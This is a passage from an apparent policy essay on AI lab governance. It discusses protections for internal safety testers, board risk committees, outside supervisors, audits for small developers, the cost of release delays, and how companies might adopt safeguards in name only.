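- Policy staff have ten working days to comment on a report before the testers may publish it. They can propose redactions only for reasons listed in advance, and an outside evaluator compares the two versions.
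- The testers have a written right to models, records and computing, and keep a log of how long each request takes.
- Nobody asks testers to write lobbying material. In the laboratory, people who had argued for one side gave slanted private estimates afterwards.
- Each year, internal auditors compare a sample of what the company told governments with what the register contained at the time.

Comparing the company's statements with the register addresses the conflict of interest most directly, and a small audit team could do it in a few weeks. No developer is known to do it. If a company adopted all six safeguards, the policy executive would manage little beyond administrative matters for the testers, and the company might question why they should report to her.

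### Founders, part-time directors and small companies

A board committee can protect a risk officer from the chief executive only if the chief executive can't replace the committee. Replacing it would be hard at Anthropic, where a separate trust elects most of the directors. At a company where one founder chooses every director, the risk committee would probably vote as the founder wished.

The outside supervisor would then be the main protection, and the founder could cancel her contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a developer facing an expensive stop might withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. They suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could refuse to deal with a developer that has no supervisor. That pressure might work on a company that needs to raise money, but a founder with plenty of his own could ignore it. He could not cancel an audit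 that the law requires, but an audit like the one in Illinois does not itself halt the work.

Directors also have other jobs, and few of them could judge a chemistry experiment, but in the example they only needed to know whether a second tester got the same result, what the head of research disputed, which test would settle it and how long that would take. The hold helped too, because the release would have waited if they had done nothing. Schuett warns that a board can suffer "assurance fatigue" when it receives too many uncoordinated reports, so only serious findings should go to the chair at once, and the rest can wait for a quarterly summary. Because serious findings go to the chair automatically, an evaluator does not have to decide whether to go over her manager's head. In one experiment, that prospect seems to have made internal auditors more timid.

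A company with 30 employees can't afford a risk officer, an audit team and a supervisor. Schuett suggests that medium-sized labs without an audit team, among which he counted DeepMind and OpenAI in 2022, either create one or give its duties to at least one person. A much smaller company could also give the job to one employee, though someone else should check any tests she runs herself. Small companies could also hire an outside firm, as Monzo did at first, or share a supervisor. Even so, Brundage and colleagues accept that some startups might decide not to launch a product because they couldn't manage even a basic audit. Rules based on a model's capabilities would spare most small companies, since few of them build the most dangerous models.

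### Slower releases and independence on paper

Stops delay releases, though perhaps by less than executives fear. If one release in four were stopped for 14 days, the average delay would be 3.5 days, or about 3% of the 110 days between major models. A single stop could still hurt a developer whose rival launched that week. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that the supervisor's power to stop training runs and releases take effect only once an agreed number of developers sign up. Moving fast can also be expensive. Schuett notes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

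Delays in checking models would matter more if checking kept falling behind development. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Neither number measures safety, because a long review can still be a poor one. But if a company starts training its next model before anyone has resolved the serious questions about the last one, unfinished checks will accumulate.

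The most serious objection is that a company could adopt all of these measures and change nothing. It could set the threshold for a stop so high that no model ever reached it, or let the list of exceptions to the supervisor's access grow until it covered everything that mattered. Vague language would make this easier. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the safety policies they read used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final say. A supervisor may also leave real powers unused. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

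Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays her pension. They also want companies to publish how many decisions changed after an objection, which they consider more informative than the number of stops. A company may have no stops because its engineers are excellent or because its supervisor is afraid to order one. But if no objection has changed a decision in two years, the objections are probably a formality.

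They would count a stop as real only if somebody had used it or tested it in front of independent observers. A company could run such a test cheaply. The head of audit would plant a realistic but false finding, tell only the chair of the risk committee and the supervisor that a drill was coming, and time how long the finding took to reach them. In the example, a real finding that took more than ten days would have arrived after the launch.
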